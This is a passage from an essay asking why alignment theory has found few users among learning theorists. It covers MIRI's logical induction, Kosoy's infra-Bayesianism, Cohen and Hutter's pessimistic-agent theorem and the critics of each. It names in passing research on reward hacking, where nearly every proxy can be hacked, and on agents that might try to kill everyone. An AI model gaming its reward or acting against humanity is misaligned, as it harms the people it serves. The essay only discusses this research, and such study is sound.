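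Soares replied that the standard method fails in the situation the paper was about. Suppose one fair coin toss decides every outcome in a run, and the learner sees the outcomes only when the run ends. After three runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes, the last all heads, a predictor that is always certain of heads has been wrong at most 110 times, so its total squared error is at most 110. A predictor that always gives heads a 50% chance has an error of 0.25 per outcome, or 277.5 in total. Because the standard method treats the last coin toss as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, it gives nearly all its weight to the first predictor, although the next run is equally likely to be tails.

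The reviewer seems to have missed this difference, but other criticisms were fair. Soares conceded that the notation was stranger than necessary because "we aren't natives to this subfield", and MIRI published clarifications of the proof. He also agreed with almost all of the harsher review, including the judgement that the result was easy to find and added little.

This is only indirect evidence about Kosoy's agenda, since she wrote just one of the reviewed works. The selection also favoured newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request. But the external reviewer of one MIRI paper, on software that reasons about its own proofs, called it "exceptionally well-written" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

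A stronger result also impressed at least one outsider. MIRI's researchers combined the aims of the two papers on logical uncertainty in a theory called logical induction, which later helped inspire the prediction market in Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper. A machine learning researcher generally regarded in the field as outstanding reviewed logical induction very positively for Open Philanthropy (2017). Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, although its own advisers remained sceptical on balance.

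### Private notation

Kosoy told Filan that she posts more or less all her work on the Alignment Forum. Filan had asked people who already followed alignment research what they wanted to hear about, and thought that many were putting off the infra-Bayesianism posts because they looked "a bit mathy" and the benefit of reading them was unclear. A learning theorist would also have had to find the forum and learn what an infradistribution was.

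Unfamiliar notation can also make connections to earlier work hard to see. Kosoy acknowledged that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent of the infra-Bayesian update rule, though as a way of ordering policies rather than in terms of sets of a-measures. Specialists in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory might not have recognised the rule in the posts.

Familiar notation looks helpful but not sufficient to get theorists to use this work, even when it is published at a learning theory conference. Cohen and Hutter's COLT paper used fairly standard terms, but no outside group has clearly extended it without Cohen. The change of vocabulary in Appel and Kosoy's paper probably helped it get into COLT, but it is too early to say whether it will lead others to use the work.

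### Small results in a large programme

The size of Kosoy's questions didn't prevent publication. She told Filan that she starts with the strongest simplifying assumptions that still leave something nontrivial to prove, and then removes them one by one. Most theorists would recognise this method, which produced the mentor theorem and the work on robust bandits.

A more plausible difficulty is that the importance of each small result depends on the larger programme. Soares thought neither paper on logical uncertainty was very compelling by itself. MIRI was interested in the fact that simple methods for respecting logic didn't fit together with simple methods for learning from patterns. A reviewer who saw only one paper was unlikely to appreciate this. By contrast, Skalse's theorem that nearly every proxy can be hacked is interesting to anyone who uses reward functions, whatever they think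 of the rest of his research.

MIRI also had an unusual view of progress. In an email that Soares published with his comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a method fit for use in a safe AI would probably have a core simple enough to fit into three paragraphs, so reviewers would think they could have come up with it themselves. He thought that a difficult proof was often a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject, and that the benefit came mainly from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were open.

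Learning theorists value simple ideas too, but they can use a new definition only if it leads to questions they know how to work on. An accepted benchmark helps because it lets them measure an improvement. The cases fit this explanation well. Kosoy's mentor theorem had no earlier bound to improve on, and nobody has published a direct improvement of it. Appel and Kosoy improved a known bound, Zhu and colleagues adapted an existing analysis, and both groups did better.

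A benchmark isn't essential, though. Collina and colleagues, for example, studied a new question with familiar tools, so familiar tools may be enough even without an established problem. This conclusion is tentative because the successful papers also had clearer links to current AI.

### Ideal agents and neural networks

Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. In 2017 he estimated a 10% chance that a mature theory of this kind would significantly help researchers build aligned AI. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an ideal reasoner had helped anyone design or repair a real system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him AIXI was useful inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. He also thought training AI to reason in ways people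 approve of was more promising, and would leave little for a theory of ideal reasoning to add.

Open Philanthropy reported similar doubts among its technical advisers, with a strong consensus that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

These doubts explain the choices of funders and machine learning practitioners better than those of learning theorists. Much of learning theory studies finite MDPs, linear bandits and other models that look nothing like a large neural network, and theorists have also accepted algorithms that no computer could run in a feasible time. The doubts better explain the choices of theorists who turned to alignment after ChatGPT, since many of them wanted to analyse methods that companies were already using.

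### The motive of catastrophic risk

Someone who doesn't expect AI to threaten humanity has less reason to study traps or unambitious agents. Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper, which leaves alignment out of its main text, is consistent with this.

The 2016 reviews are evidence that disagreement about AI risk was not the main reason. Before sending out the papers, Open Philanthropy told MIRI that it would ask the external reviewers how much the results improved the understanding of reasoning, not how much they reduced AI risk. Even by this standard, none of the four academics who reviewed the two papers on logical uncertainty was impressed. Van Roy's separate framework shows that concern about catastrophe does not reliably lead theorists to the older work either.

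MIRI's reputation may have mattered as well. Open Philanthropy, a funder that had spoken to many researchers, believed that the way MIRI communicated had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. But Open Philanthropy named no one who had stayed away for this reason.

Dewey pointed out that researchers and students in Russell's group at Berkeley had taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as how to specify values and how to build an AI that accepts correction. If MIRI's reputation or style were the main problem, he argued, it should have discouraged work on these topics too. This is weaker evidence about learning theorists, because Russell's group was working on alignment. On the other hand, Dewey considered MIRI's work on decision theory a significant advance in philosophy, yet it had won few advocates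 among philosophers, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication.

### Ideas that theorists found elsewhere

In at least two cases, mainstream theorists seem to have arrived at alignment researchers' ideas independently. Pour and colleagues' work on questions with several right answers resembles Kosoy's, and Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling resembles the imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed.

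These cases suggest that lack of exposure is part of the explanation. Publishing in a mainstream venue doesn't solve the problem, since the paper on the imitator had appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The cases also show that theorists don't dislike the mathematics. But both groups started from problems with current AI, and they might have ignored the same ideas if they had first met them in a paper about ideal agents. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of exposure from that of motivation.

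The theory may also have spread less because few people can explain it. Most people who have extended it have a personal connection to its authors or to the alignment community, which fits this explanation. Kim and Lee in South Korea are the clearest exception. But the same pattern would appear if the theory were easy to learn and few strangers wanted to use it. Kosoy's doctoral research in Moran's group may provide a better test, because Moran's other students can now learn the theory from someone nearby.

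### Cohen's complaint

Alignment researchers, who have a motive that many learning theorists lack, also paid little attention to Cohen and Hutter's theorem. Someone who is evidently Cohen complained about this on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent would not try to kill everyone, and he believed most safety researchers would have confidently predicted that no such theorem would ever appear in the academic literature. But as far as he knew, no AI safety syllabus included it. He objected mainly that people didn't investigate whether the proposal's weaknesses could be fixed, and he didn't claim to have solved the problem of AI risk. An Alignment Forum post about the theorem has a score of 28 and only one comment, a summary that Rohin Shah had written for a newsletter.

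A reader who admired Cohen's work, and had included his imitation paper in a syllabus, replied that Cohen was overstating the theorem. The guarantee covers only an agent that updates its beliefs in a particular way and whose initial beliefs include the truth. The reader thought academic theorists typically make a problem tractable this way, with assumptions that greatly reduce its relevance. Cohen answered that most other work relies on equally strong assumptions without stating them, and that making algorithms more tractable is ordinary work for computer scientists.

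The reader also thought the theorem required a human mentor with access to the truth about the universe. Cohen said that it assumes nothing about the mentor, who "could be a two-year-old or a corpse". He was right about the theorem, but the reader's concern was also reasonable, because a careless mentor could still cause a disaster. Even such an interested reader misunderstood a central assumption, which supports the view that more people are needed to explain the theory. The reader said that very few people in the alignment community had the background to follow it.

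The complaint is one author's view of his own work, but it counts against explanations that apply only to learning theorists. Indifference to catastrophic risk can't explain why people focused on that risk also passed over the theorem. Impracticality is a better explanation, since it matters to both groups, and Cohen has tried to reduce it. His Oxford doctoral thesis (Cohen, 2023) combined the case for pessimistic agents with a faster way to estimate uncertainty, which outperformed comparable methods on regression benchmarks.

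### Is uptake a fair measure?

The agenda may have attracted few learning theorists partly because its researchers deliberately chose unpopular problems. Soares wrote that MIRI looked for questions that didn't suit the established methods of computer science, because it expected to add more there than in areas where many capable people were already working. He thought some deep problems might not be especially hard, only poorly suited to the usual tools. Kosoy also gives priority to neglected questions. Few people are likely to use results on such problems at first, even if the results are good.

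Useful theory can also come long before its main application. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares the study of agents to the theory of computation. Turing worked out what computers can and can't do in 1936 without experiments, and theorists worked out much of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. Altair argues that researchers already have enough information about agents and mainly need to understand it better. He thinks experiments on current AI systems wouldn't help because those systems don't yet show the behaviour he wants to explain.

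One commenter on Altair's post objected that people remember the theories that succeeded and forget the rest. Computation may have been unusually easy to define simply, and nobody knows whether agency is similar. The commenter also argued that a theory of agents should be able to explain something about humans or existing AI, which researchers can study now. Another commenter answered that most experiments end in obscurity too, and that a few successes of abstract thought, such as information theory, were valuable enough to justify many failures.

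The Bradley–Terry model became central to training chatbots through RLHF 70 years after its publication, which gives some reason to be patient with theoretical work. But statisticians had used the model for ranking throughout that time, while AIXI and infra-Bayesianism have no comparable record outside alignment.

Low uptake is therefore weak evidence that the theory is wrong or worthless, especially for papers published since 2025. It is stronger evidence that the theory won't help in time. A proof that nobody uses for 50 years can still be good mathematics, but it can't make an AI safer if developers deploy that AI within the next ten years.
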